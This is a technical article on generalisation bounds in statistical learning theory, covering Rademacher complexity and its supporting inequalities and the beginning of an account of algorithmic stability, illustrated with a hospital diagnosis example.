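# Rademacher complexity and algorithmic stability as routes to generalisation bounds

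## Why training error understates test error

Training picks a model because it does well on a finite set of examples, so the model's error on those examples is usually lower than its error on new ones. Statistical learning theory studies this difference, and a generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on it.

Theorists have long used Rademacher complexity and algorithmic stability to prove generalisation bounds. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, while algorithmic stability measures how much the learned model changes when one training example is replaced. According to *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026), Devroye and Wagner analysed nearest-neighbour methods through stability in 1979, and Bousquet and Elisseeff gave the idea its standard form in 2002. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*,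 Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) list serious negative results for Rademacher bounds alongside some encouraging ones, and judge that it remains unclear after much investigation whether these bounds explain anything about practical neural networks.

### Risk, gap and excess risk

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) uses the example of predicting whether a patient has a certain disease from two biological markers. Suppose a hospital wants a rule for this and has n = 10,000 patient records, each with the two markers and a label for whether the patient has the disease.

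Each record is an example z = (x, y), where x is the pair of markers and y is the label, +1 for disease and −1 for none. The n examples form the training sample S. The theory assumes that they come independently from one distribution D, and that future patients come from D too. The bounds discussed here depend on these assumptions. For example, people who live at high altitude have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level, so the bounds do not cover a rule fitted on the coast and used in a mountain town, where the distribution is different.

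A hypothesis h is a rule that turns x into a prediction. In the hospital example, each hypothesis is a straight line across the plane of the two markers, with "disease" on one side and "no disease" on the other. The hypothesis class H is the set of all such lines, and the hospital must fix it before seeing the data. A loss ℓ(h, z) between 0 and some maximum M scores each prediction. The zero-one loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so M = 1. The right loss depends on the user. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs a 2,000-kroner call-out.

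The remaining definitions follow from these:

- Population risk, or test risk: R(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)], the expected loss on a fresh example from D.
- Empirical risk, or training risk: R_S(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h, z_i), the average loss on the sample.
- Generalisation gap: R(h) − R_S(h).
- Excess risk: R(h) minus the lowest population risk that any hypothesis in H achieves.

If the chosen line misdiagnoses 8% of the 10,000 records and 11% of future patients, the generalisation gap is 3 percentage points. If the best possible line would misdiagnose 10% of future patients, the excess risk is 1 percentage point.

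A limit on the gap usually gives a limit on the excess risk as well. Let ĥ be an empirical risk minimiser (ERM), meaning a hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk in H, and let h* be the hypothesis with the lowest population risk. Then

R(ĥ) − R(h*) = [R(ĥ) − R_S(ĥ)] + [R_S(ĥ) − R_S(h*)] + [R_S(h*) − R(h*)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no hypothesis in H has a lower empirical risk than ĥ. The last bracket is easy to bound, because it concerns a single hypothesis that does not depend on the sample. Only the first bracket, the gap of ĥ, still needs to be bounded.

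But a model with a small gap can still be bad. A rule that declares everyone healthy, for example, will misdiagnose about the same share of future patients as past ones. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that a small class protects against overfitting, where error on fresh data is much higher than on the training data, but not against underfitting, where the training error is itself high.

### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

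Suppose a doctor draws one line before looking at any records. Its losses on the 10,000 records are then independent random numbers with mean R(h), much like tosses of a biased coin, and R_S(h) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits how far such an average can stray:

P[R(h) − R_S(h) ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−2nε²/M²).

The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity is at least c > 0 with probability at most its mean divided by c. For any t > 0, the summed losses fall short by at least nε exactly when e^(t × shortfall) ≥ e^(tnε), so the probability of such a shortfall is at most e^(−tnε) times the mean of e^(t × shortfall). Because the examples are independent, this mean is a product of n factors, each at most exp(t²M²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. The probability is therefore at most exp(−tnε + nt²M²/8). This bound is smallest at t = 4ε/M², which gives the stated result.

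Now set the right-hand side equal to δ, the allowed probability of failure, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) − R_S(h) ≤ M √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the width is √(3.00/20,000), or about 0.012. If the doctor's line gets 10% of the records wrong, its true error rate is below 11.3% with 95% confidence. The width shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it requires four times as much data.

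Hoeffding's advantage over Chebyshev's inequality, an older tool that uses only the variance, grows as δ shrinks. In the same setting, Chebyshev's limit is 0.022, which is not much worse than Hoeffding's. At a failure probability of one in a million, Chebyshev's limit rises to 5, which is useless for an error rate, while Hoeffding's rises only to 0.026.

### Choosing after seeing the data

Suppose a million predictors each label every possible patient by coin toss, and we test them all on the same 100 training records. A typical predictor gets about 50 labels right. The probability that a particular one gets at least 73 right is about 2.3 in a million, and for at least 74 it is about 0.8 in a million. The best of the million will therefore typically get 73 or 74 right, but its accuracy on new patients is still 50%.

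For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between training error and true error at 12 percentage points. Applied to the winner, whose training error is 26%, it would give a true error of at most 38%. The winner's true error is 50%, so the actual gap is 24 points, twice the bound.

Seldin compares choosing a hypothesis by its training error to picking an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one trial shot. Any poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye, and with enough poor archers, one of them probably will.

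The argument fails where it assumes that the losses are independent draws with mean R(h). Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, explains this using "bad" samples, those on which a hypothesis has a large gap between training and true error. Hoeffding's inequality makes bad samples rare for each fixed hypothesis, but they can differ from one hypothesis to the next. The inequality therefore does not rule out that every sample is bad for whichever hypothesis the learner picks from it. Minimising training error makes such a choice more likely, since a low training error can come from a low true error or from a lucky sample.

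Selecting predictors by their training error can make that error understate test error, even when each predictor beats chance only slightly on the sample. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe a procedure that draws random binary predictors, keeps those that beat chance on the sample, and takes a majority vote among them. The vote fits the sample better than chance, but its true risk is still 1/2 because it is a vote among random functions.

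In practice the effect is usually smaller than in textbook examples, but it is measurable. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a survey of 2,047 benchmark datasets, measured how much AUC rises when the same model is trained with several random seeds and only the best run is reported. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Reporting the best of 10 seeds inflated it by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 by 0.026. This inflation shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, and is practically gone at 5,000.

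### Two remedies

One remedy is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap for every hypothesis in the class at once, so the bound holds whichever one the learner picks. For a finite class, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this by adding up the individual failure probabilities: the chance that at least one of |H| hypotheses has a gap above ε is at most |H| exp(−2nε²/M²). Solving for ε as before gives a limit of M √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) for all of them simultaneously. For the million coin-tossers and 100 records this is 0.29, enough to cover the winner's 24 points. With 10,000 records it is 0.029, only a little over twice the limit for one hypothesis. Counting hypotheses doesn't work for infinite classes such as the straight lines, and it gives a looser bound than necessary even for finite ones, since similar rules tend to do well by chance on the same samples. Rademacher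 complexity replaces the count with the class's average ability to match random plus-or-minus-one signs.

The other remedy is to analyse the learner without restricting the class. If the learned model barely depends on any single training example, it cannot have adapted much to chance features of the sample, so each training example is nearly as good a test of the model as a fresh one. Uniform stability measures this dependence by γ, the largest change in the loss at any point when one training example is replaced. Picking the best coin-tosser is about as unstable as a procedure can be, with γ = 1, because replacing one record can change which predictor wins, and the new winner disagrees with the old one on half of all patients. A learner that ignores its data has γ = 0, and its training and test error are equal on average. Most learners of interest lie between these cases, and a learner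 can be stable even when it chooses from an enormous class.

Both proofs rely on McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of the sample. In words: if a function depends on n independent inputs, and replacing any one input can change its value only a little, then the function is almost always close to its mean. In symbols, suppose replacing the i-th input changes f by at most c_i, whatever the other inputs are. Then

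P[f(z_1, …, z_n) − E f ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−2ε² / Σ c_i²).

When f is the average loss of a fixed hypothesis, each c_i is M/n, the squares sum to M²/n, and the result is Hoeffding's inequality. In the Rademacher proof presented by Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) in *Mathematics of Data Science*, f is the largest gap between population and empirical risk over the whole class. Replacing one example shifts every hypothesis's empirical risk by at most M/n, so it shifts the largest gap by at most M/n too. In the classical stability proof, f is the gap of the learned model. Replacing an example also changes this model, so the population risk can move by up to γ and the empirical risk by up to γ + M/n, which gives c_i = 2γ + M/n.

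### Expected, high-probability and vacuous bounds

An expected bound limits the gap averaged over all samples D could produce, while a high-probability bound limits it on all but a fraction δ of samples. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen point out that uniform stability immediately gives an expected bound of γ, but that this guarantees nothing about the one sample a practitioner has. For example, a learner with a gap of +0.3 on half of all samples and −0.3 on the other half has an expected gap of zero.

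Excess risk cannot be negative, so Markov's inequality converts a bound on its expected value into one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but multiplies the bound by 1/δ. An expected excess risk of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.2 at δ = 0.05 and of 1 at δ = 0.01. The corresponding factor in Hoeffding's limit, √ln(1/δ), rises only from 1.7 to 2.1. Much of the technical work on stability has gone into getting this milder dependence on δ.

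A bound can also be correct but uninformative. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that a model with d parameters, stored at 64-bit precision, belongs to a finite class of at most 2^(64d) hypotheses, so the finite-class limit applies. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, a line across the marker plane, which has three parameters, has a gap of at most 0.08. For a network with a million parameters the limit is 47, although the gap cannot exceed 1. A bound that is no better than this trivial limit is called vacuous. For a two-class problem, a bound is useless in practice if it allows an error rate of 50%.

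Nagarajan doesn't much mind vacuous bounds when the purpose is explanation. A loose bound may still rise and fall with the true gap between training and test error as the labels get noisier or the model gets wider. He considers a bound more fundamentally flawed if it gets the effect of training-set size wrong.

### The shape of the loss, and regularisation

The zero-one loss is hard to minimise because it jumps from 0 to 1 as a line crosses a data point, so learners usually train on a substitute that is easier to minimise. The prediction depends on the product w·x, where w is the vector of parameters. The proofs repeatedly use three properties of the loss as a function of w.

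- It is L-Lipschitz if |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w′, z)| ≤ L‖w − w′‖, so that L is its steepest slope.
- It is s-smooth if its gradient satisfies ‖∇ℓ(w, z) − ∇ℓ(w′, z)‖ ≤ s‖w − w′‖, so that the slope itself changes no faster than s.
- It is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss has no local minimum that is not also a global one.

For inputs with ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and labels of ±1, the common losses compare as follows.

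| Loss | Formula | Convex | L | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if y(w·x) ≤ 0, else 0 | no | none | none |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) | yes | 1 | none |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x))) | yes | 1 | 1/4 |
| Squared | (w·x − y)² | yes | 2(Λ + 1) if ‖w‖ ≤ Λ | 2 |

If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the parameters w, and replacing one training example moves w by a distance a, then the loss at any point changes by at most L·a.

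Regularisation means deliberately restricting the fit. The hospital could allow only parameters with ‖w‖ ≤ Λ, which suits the uniform-convergence route because it shrinks the class. Or it could minimise R_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a convex loss, the penalty makes the objective strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Changing a single example can then shift the minimum only slightly, which suits the stability route. In both cases, too much restriction raises the training error.

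### What held-out data can and cannot do

A much simpler way to estimate population risk is to keep some records out of training. The model is a fixed hypothesis with respect to those records, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and 10,000 of them are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.012 for any learner.

The guarantee holds only if nobody uses the held-out records to choose anything. Seldin's example is a practitioner who tests a nearest-neighbour model, dislikes the result, trains a neural network, and keeps whichever does better on the test set. The winner's test error is biased for the same reason as the winning coin-tosser's. If the k candidate models do not depend on earlier test results, the bias is modest, of order √(log k / n), a result restated in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). For 500 models and a test set of 50,000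 images, the finite-class limit gives about 0.01 at δ = 0.05. In principle, the bias can be far larger when models are chosen using earlier test results. In practice, researchers have reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and the best models still carried over well to freshly collected images.

A held-out set thus gives a tight, easily computed estimate of how well a finished model will do, usually much tighter than any bound from the training data. A bound can help explain why the model does well on new data, which the held-out estimate does not. Some bounds can also be computed before training. The finite-class bound depends only on |H|, n, M and δ, so the hospital can work out how many records it needs before it collects them.

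## Proofs by Rademacher complexity: bounding every hypothesis in a class

Rademacher complexity works even for infinite classes such as the hospital's straight lines. It measures how closely the best line can match coin tosses that replace the diagnoses in the hospital's records. A class that matches coin tosses well could also have matched the real diagnoses by luck.

### The definition, and a case to do by hand

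Let G be a set of functions and z_1, …, z_n a sample. The empirical Rademacher complexity of G is

Rad_S(G) = E_σ [ sup_{g ∈ G} (1/n) Σ σ_i g(z_i) ].

Each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. "Sup" is the largest value that the functions in G reach or approach. The expected Rademacher complexity, Rad(G), is the average of Rad_S(G) over samples of size n drawn from D.

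Suppose three patients have marker levels 1, 2 and 3, and each hypothesis diagnoses disease in everyone above some cut-off. These hypotheses can produce only four sets of diagnoses: −−−, −−+, −++ and +++. The random signs have eight equally likely patterns.

| Random signs | Best any cut-off can do | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| −−−, −−+, −++, +++ | matches all three | 1 |
| +−−, ++−, +−+, −+− | matches two, misses one | 1/3 |

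The average is (4 × 1 + 4 × 1/3)/8 = 2/3, which is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the cut-off rules on these patients. According to Boyd-Graber's *Classification*, complexity ranges from 0 for a single hypothesis, because the signs cancel on average, to 1 for a class that can produce every labelling.

For hypotheses that output ±1, the correlation with the signs is 1 minus twice the error rate, so Rad_S(H) equals 1 − 2 × (the average lowest training error on random labels). For the cut-off rules, the average lowest error is 1/6, which gives 2/3 again. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* that physicists had been calculating this lowest error for decades, as the ground-state energy of a disordered system.

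The bound uses the complexity of the losses, so let ℓ∘H be the set of functions z ↦ ℓ(h, z) for h in H. With zero-one loss and ±1 outputs, the loss is (1 − y·h(x))/2. The constant 1/2 averages to zero when multiplied by the random signs, and the products −y_iσ_i have the same distribution as the signs σ_i, so Rad_S(ℓ∘H) is half of Rad_S(H). For the three patients, Rad_S(ℓ∘H) is 1/3.

### The main theorem

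Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M and nobody has used the data to choose H. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 2Rad(ℓ∘H) + M √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The proof starts from the largest gap in the class, Φ(S) = sup_h [R(h) − R_S(h)]. Whichever hypothesis the learner picks, its gap is at most Φ(S). Replacing one example changes Φ(S) by at most M/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality, Φ(S) exceeds its mean by more than M √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. The remaining step is to bound the mean of Φ(S).

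The difficulty is that R(h) involves the unknown distribution. Imagine a second sample S′ of n fresh examples z′_1, …, z′_n, which theorists call a ghost sample because nobody ever collects it. The average of R_S′(h) over ghost samples is R(h). Picking the worst hypothesis separately for each ghost sample gives at least as large a value as picking one for all of them, so

E Φ(S) ≤ E sup_h (1/n) Σ [ℓ(h, z′_i) − ℓ(h, z_i)].

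Now both samples are finite, and z_i and z′_i are independent draws from the same distribution. Swapping them flips the sign of the i-th term without changing the average. So toss a coin for each i, and swap the pair if it lands tails. This multiplies each term by a random sign σ_i, and the average still does not change:

E Φ(S) ≤ E sup_h (1/n) Σ σ_i [ℓ(h, z′_i) − ℓ(h, z_i)].

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the right-hand side is at most a term for S′ plus a term for S. Each term equals Rad(ℓ∘H), since −σ_i has the same distribution as σ_i, and adding them gives the factor of 2 in the theorem. Theorists call this argument symmetrisation.

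The factor 2 can make the bound much looser. For the million coin-tossing predictors and 100 records in the previous section, where the winner matches 73 or 74 labels, the mean worst gap and Rad(ℓ∘H) are both about 0.235. The theorem therefore gives 0.47, plus 0.12 for confidence at δ = 0.05, whereas counting the hypotheses gave 0.29. Rademacher complexity improves on counting only when hypotheses resemble each other, as neighbouring lines do. But the loss from symmetrisation is never more than a constant factor and a small remainder, because a converse result shows that Rad(ℓ∘H) is at most twice the mean of the largest gap in either direction, plus M/√n.

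*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives a computer-checked version of the proof for gaps in both directions, written in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics. With uncountably many hypotheses, the worst gap may not have a well-defined probability distribution, an issue that textbooks usually leave implicit but the formal proof had to settle. Sonoda and colleagues prove that the distribution is well defined if the loss varies continuously with the parameters and a countable set of parameter values comes arbitrarily close to all the others. Linear models and ordinary neural networks with continuous losses meet both conditions.

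Vapnik and Chervonenkis used a form of symmetrisation in 1971, before Rademacher complexity was introduced, to prove bounds based on counting labellings. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) credits Koltchinskii; Mendelson; and Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi with first proposing the random-sign average itself as a measure of complexity, in work published in 2001 and 2002. *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers* (Koltchinskii and Panchenko) applied it to boosting and neural networks. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) then gave general risk bounds and rules for calculating the complexity of large classes from that of simpler ones.

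Constants differ between papers. Bartlett and Mendelson take the absolute value of the sum and include a factor of 2 in the definition, so their main bound has no 2 in front of the complexity.

### A version for the data in hand

The hospital cannot calculate Rad(ℓ∘H), because it depends on D. But replacing one example changes Rad_S(ℓ∘H) by at most M/n, so a second use of McDiarmid's inequality shows that the empirical complexity is close to the expected one. Allowing a failure probability of δ/2 for each use gives

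R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 2Rad_S(ℓ∘H) + 3M √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The factor of 3 comes from adding one deviation for the worst gap and two for the complexity, because the bound includes twice the complexity. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.041, compared with 0.012 in the first version.

In principle, the hospital could estimate Rad_S by experiment, since Bartlett and Mendelson prove that a single draw of the random signs usually gives a good estimate. But each draw requires finding the hypothesis that best fits the signs, which Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, notes is typically computationally hard. An ordinary training run that stops short of the best fit underestimates the complexity, so the resulting bound is not guaranteed to hold. Theorists therefore usually derive an upper limit on Rad_S by hand.

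### Contraction, and the linear class

Most learners output a score, such as w·x, and the loss is a function of the score and the label. Suppose this function is L-Lipschitz in the score, as the hinge and logistic losses are with L = 1. The contraction lemma then gives

Rad_S(ℓ∘H) ≤ L · Rad_S(H),

where Rad_S(H) is the complexity of the scores.

To see why, fix every sign except σ_1, and let A(h) be the sum of the other terms. Averaging over the two values of σ_1 gives half of the largest value of A(h) + A(h′) + ℓ(h, z_1) − ℓ(h′, z_1) over all pairs h, h′. The difference between the two losses is at most L|h(x_1) − h′(x_1)|, and the absolute value can be dropped because exchanging h and h′ leaves A(h) + A(h′) unchanged. The original average is therefore at most the same average with L·h(x_1) in place of the loss. Repeating this for the remaining examples proves the lemma.

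The zero-one loss jumps as the score changes sign, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Koltchinskii and Panchenko replace it with a ramp loss based on the margin, which is y times the score and is positive when the prediction is correct. The ramp equals 1 for margins below 0 and falls linearly to 0 at margin γ. It is never below the zero-one loss and has Lipschitz constant 1/γ, so the true error rate is at most the average ramp loss on the training data, plus (2/γ)Rad(H), plus the confidence term. If a classifier gets most training examples right by a wide margin, γ can be large, which makes the complexity term smaller.

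Bartlett and Mendelson show that weighted averages of functions in a class have the same complexity as the class itself, because the correlation with fixed signs is largest at one of the original functions. A vote among a thousand cut-off rules therefore has no larger complexity term than a single cut-off rule, provided the weights sum to 1 and the margin γ is the same. This helps to explain why boosting, which takes a weighted vote among many simple rules, can add rules without overfitting much.

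Linear predictors have a short calculation of their own. Let H be the scores w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ Λ, and let every input satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ B. For fixed signs, the best w points in the direction of Σσ_i x_i and has length Λ, so

Rad_S(H) = (Λ/n) E‖Σ σ_i x_i‖ ≤ (Λ/n) √(E‖Σ σ_i x_i‖²) = (Λ/n) √(Σ‖x_i‖²) ≤ ΛB/√n.

The first inequality holds because the mean of a quantity is at most the square root of the mean of its square. The next equality holds because σ_iσ_j averages to zero when i ≠ j, which removes the cross terms. With contraction, the complexity term in the risk bound is at most 2LΛB/√n.

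The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so it also covers kernel methods, which fit a linear predictor in a space with very many or infinitely many dimensions. The bound is close to exact in at least one setting. Abbara and colleagues calculated the complexity of linear scores for inputs with independent random coordinates, as n and the dimension grow in proportion. Their limit agrees with ΛB/√n.

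If the absolute values of the weights instead sum to at most W, and every input coordinate is at most X in absolute value, the best w puts all its weight on one coordinate. With d coordinates and two signs, there are only 2d candidates, so the complexity is at most XW √(2 ln(2d)/n). For a million coordinates, √(2 ln(2d)) is about 5.4.

### Massart's lemma and the VC dimension

The step from 2d candidates to a logarithm uses Massart's lemma. Let A be a finite set of vectors in n dimensions, each of length at most r. Then

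E max_{a ∈ A} (1/n) Σ σ_i a_i ≤ r √(2 ln|A|) / n.

Let M be the maximum of Σσ_i a_i over a in A. For any t > 0, e^(t E[M]) is at most E[e^(tM)], which is at most the sum over A of E[e^(tΣσ_i a_i)]. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each term of this sum by e^(t²r²/2). So E[M] ≤ ln|A|/t + tr²/2, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln|A|)/r.

A class of ±1-valued hypotheses may be infinite, but it produces at most 2^n labellings of n examples. Each labelling is a vector of Euclidean length √n, so the lemma gives Rad_S(H) ≤ √(2 ln N/n), where N is the number of labellings the class produces on the sample. For the three patients, N = 4 and the bound is 0.96, while the exact value is 0.67.

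For large samples, N comes from the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the size d of the largest set of points on which the class can produce all 2^d labellings. Straight lines in the plane have d = 3. They can separate three corners of a triangle in every way, but no set of four points: either one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or the points form a quadrilateral and no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Sauer's lemma, which Mohri proves by induction, limits the number of labellings of n ≥ d points to (en/d)^d. That is polynomial in n, while the number of possible labellings grows exponentially. With zero-one loss this gives, for every h in H,

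R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √(2d ln(en/d)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For the hospital's lines and 10,000 records, the complexity term is 0.074 and the confidence term is 0.012. With 95% confidence, every line the hospital could pick has a true error rate at most 8.6 percentage points above its training error.

A class with a single parameter can have infinite VC dimension. Mohri's example is the class of functions sin(ωt), whose signs can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every way as ω varies. Unlike Rademacher complexity, the VC dimension ignores the distribution of the data. If the markers came in only ten distinct combinations, the lines could produce at most 2^10 labellings of the 10,000 records, and the complexity term would be at most 0.037, half the VC figure.

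### Covering numbers and Dudley's integral

Classes with real-valued outputs usually produce infinitely many vectors on a sample, so Massart's lemma does not apply directly. But many of these vectors are nearly the same. Measure the distance between two functions by their root-mean-square difference on the sample, and let N(u) be the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within distance u of one of them. This is the covering number at scale u. Replacing each function by its nearest neighbour in the cover changes its correlation with any signs by at most u. If every function has root-mean-square size at most c, this and Massart's lemma give

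Rad_S(G) ≤ u + c √(2 ln N(u)/n).

A small u makes the first term small but the second large. Dudley's integral improves on this trade-off by using many scales at once. It approximates each function first by a member of a coarse cover, then corrects it with a finer cover, and so on. The corrections shrink, so the many functions in the fine covers do less harm. In the form that Sonoda and colleagues verified, with any ε between 0 and c/2,

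Rad_S(G) ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u running from ε to c/2.

For classes with VC dimension d, Dudley's integral removes the logarithm and gives a bound of order √(d/n), but with a large constant. For example, take the functions in a p-dimensional linear space whose root-mean-square size on the sample is at most 1. A direct calculation like the one for linear predictors bounds their complexity by √(p/n). The covering number at scale u is at most (3/u)^p, from which Dudley's integral gives a bound of about 9.9 √(p/n). With p = 3 and n = 10,000, the single-scale bound is only about 4.2 √(p/n), even with its logarithm. Dudley's integral is therefore useful for finding how a bound scales with n, but its numerical value can be loose.

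### Rates near 1/n

None of these complexity terms shrinks faster than 1/√n. Bartlett and colleagues explain that the ordinary, global complexity covers the whole class, while a learner that minimises training error probably picks a hypothesis from the small part of the class where error is small. Their local Rademacher complexity covers only that part.

The gain comes from the variance. Let g_h(z) = ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h*, z) be the extra loss of h over the best hypothesis h*. Its mean is the excess risk of h, and for the ERM its average on the sample is never positive. Suppose that for some constant κ,

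E[g_h²] ≤ κ E[g_h] for every h in H.

A hypothesis with excess risk r then has extra losses with variance at most κr, so their sample average typically differs from r by at most about √(κr/n). This is smaller than r when r is well above κ/n. A hypothesis with excess risk much larger than κ/n will therefore almost always have a higher average loss on the sample than h*, in which case it cannot be the ERM.

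To handle all hypotheses at once, let ψ(r) be κ times the complexity of the set containing the functions g_h with E[g_h²] ≤ r and their scaled-down copies. ψ(r) grows no faster than √r, so ψ(r*) = r* for exactly one positive r*. In the p-dimensional example, ψ(r) is at most κ√(rp/n), so r* ≤ κ²p/n. The theorem bounds the ERM's excess risk by a constant times r*/κ, plus a term of order 1/n. For classes with VC dimension d, the corresponding rate is d ln(n/d)/n.

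The constants matter here too. Bartlett and colleagues give two versions of the theorem. The complexity term has a factor of 704 in the first and 6 in the second, which is the version with scaled-down copies. A free parameter K multiplies this factor. With p = 3, n = 10,000, κ = 1, K = 2, 95% confidence and extra losses between −1 and 1, the second version limits the excess risk to 0.013, while the complexity term alone is 0.42 in the first.

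The variance condition does not always hold. It holds for squared loss when the functions are bounded and the class is convex. For zero-one loss, it can fail if many patients' diagnoses are close to coin tosses. Two rules may then disagree on many patients and still have almost the same risk, so the variance of the extra loss is large while its mean is tiny. Mammen and Tsybakov gave conditions on the noise that rule this out. The fast rate also does not apply to the generalisation gap. If a fixed hypothesis has a true error rate of 10%, its training error still typically differs from that by about 0.3/√n.

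Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, reach the fast rate with less machinery. Their offset Rademacher complexity subtracts a penalty inside the supremum:

E_σ sup_g (1/n) Σ [σ_i g(x_i) − c·g(x_i)²].

A function with large values can correlate strongly with the signs, but it also incurs a large penalty. For linear functions with p parameters, the supremum has a closed form, and its average over the signs is exactly p/(4cn) if the inputs span all p dimensions. For a finite class of N functions, the offset complexity is at most ln N/(2cn), whereas Massart's lemma would give a rate of √(ln N/n).

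The penalty comes from the geometry of squared loss. If the class is convex, every h in it has training loss exceeding the ERM's by at least the mean squared difference between their predictions. A non-convex class can lack this property, so Liang and colleagues use a two-step estimator that finds the ERM, then searches for the best mixture of the ERM and one other member of the class. The inequality then holds for this estimator, with the mean squared difference multiplied by 1/18. Their bound on the expected excess risk requires bounded functions and noise. In the unbounded case, they prove a high-probability bound under the condition that no function's mean square on the sample is much smaller than its expected square.

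*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to neural networks. Its slow-rate analysis starts from the largest gap in either direction. For the fast rate, it subtracts the excess risk from twice the gap before taking the supremum. For regression with bounded noise, this gives networks of suitable size a squared error of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where β is the smoothness of the target and d the number of inputs. When β = d, the exponent is −2/3. These results assume that training finds the exact ERM.

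### What the proof needs, and what it ignores

The examples must be independent draws from one distribution. McDiarmid's inequality requires only independence, but the swap with the ghost sample also requires that the examples share a distribution. If the 10,000 records were ten visits from each of 1,000 patients, swapping one visit for a different patient's would change the distribution of the sample, and the proof would fail at that step.

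The loss must also be bounded, or at least rarely large. Otherwise, a rare patient with an enormous loss could be missing from the sample and still dominate the population risk.

The remaining requirement, that the class not depend on the sample, is easier to break by accident. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with whole numbers modulo 19. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The straight-line rules a_1x + a_0 form a class of 361 functions, and one of them, f(x) = x, fits. The rules x³ − 4x² + a_1x + a_0 also form a class of 361 functions, and one of them fits too, but it predicts f(0) = 9 instead of 0. Ebtekar and colleagues chose the terms x³ − 4x² by looking at the three observations, so swapping an example with its ghost in the proof would change the class. Bounds for classes that depend on the data need an extra argument, which uses stability.

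The proof makes no assumption about the learning algorithm, so the main theorem gives the same bound for any method that picks a hypothesis from H. The method could be exact ERM, gradient descent stopped early, or a doctor choosing a line by eye after studying the records. For the same reason, the bound must allow for any line in H with a large gap, even if the algorithm would never choose that line.

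## Proofs by algorithmic stability: bounding the effect of one training example

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new patient the diagnosis of the most similar patient on record. It can reproduce any labelling of distinct patients, so its hypothesis class has a Rademacher complexity of 1, and the bound from the ghost-sample proof is vacuous. In 1978, Rogers and Wagner instead analysed the rule using the fact that one record decides the prediction only for new patients for whom it is the most similar record, on average 1/n of new patients.

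Rogers and Wagner's result depends on how the rule searches. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, contrast this with VC theory, where only the size of the search space matters. Devroye and Wagner extended the result to other local rules in 1979. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, trace the idea back a little further, to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 analysis of support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin.

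### Notions of stability

Write A(S) for the model that a learner produces from the sample S, and S^(i) for the same sample with z_i replaced by another example z′. The learner has uniform stability γ if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S^(i)), z)| ≤ γ

for every sample S, every position i, every replacement z′ and every test point z. The definition does not mention the distribution D, so γ is a property of the learner and the loss alone.

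Bousquet and Elisseeff define stability by removing a training example instead of replacing it. If removing an example changes a learner's loss by at most γ, replacing one changes it by at most 2γ, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. All values of γ below refer to replacement.

| Notion | What can change only a little |
|---|---|
| Argument stability | the learned parameters, for every sample |
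| Uniform stability | the loss at every point, for every sample |
| On-average stability | the loss at the replaced example, averaged over samples |
| Leave-one-out stability | the loss at a fresh point after a removal, averaged over samples |
| Error stability | the population risk |

Argument stability implies uniform stability if the loss is Lipschitz in the parameters. Uniform stability implies the three notions below it if all of them use the same convention.

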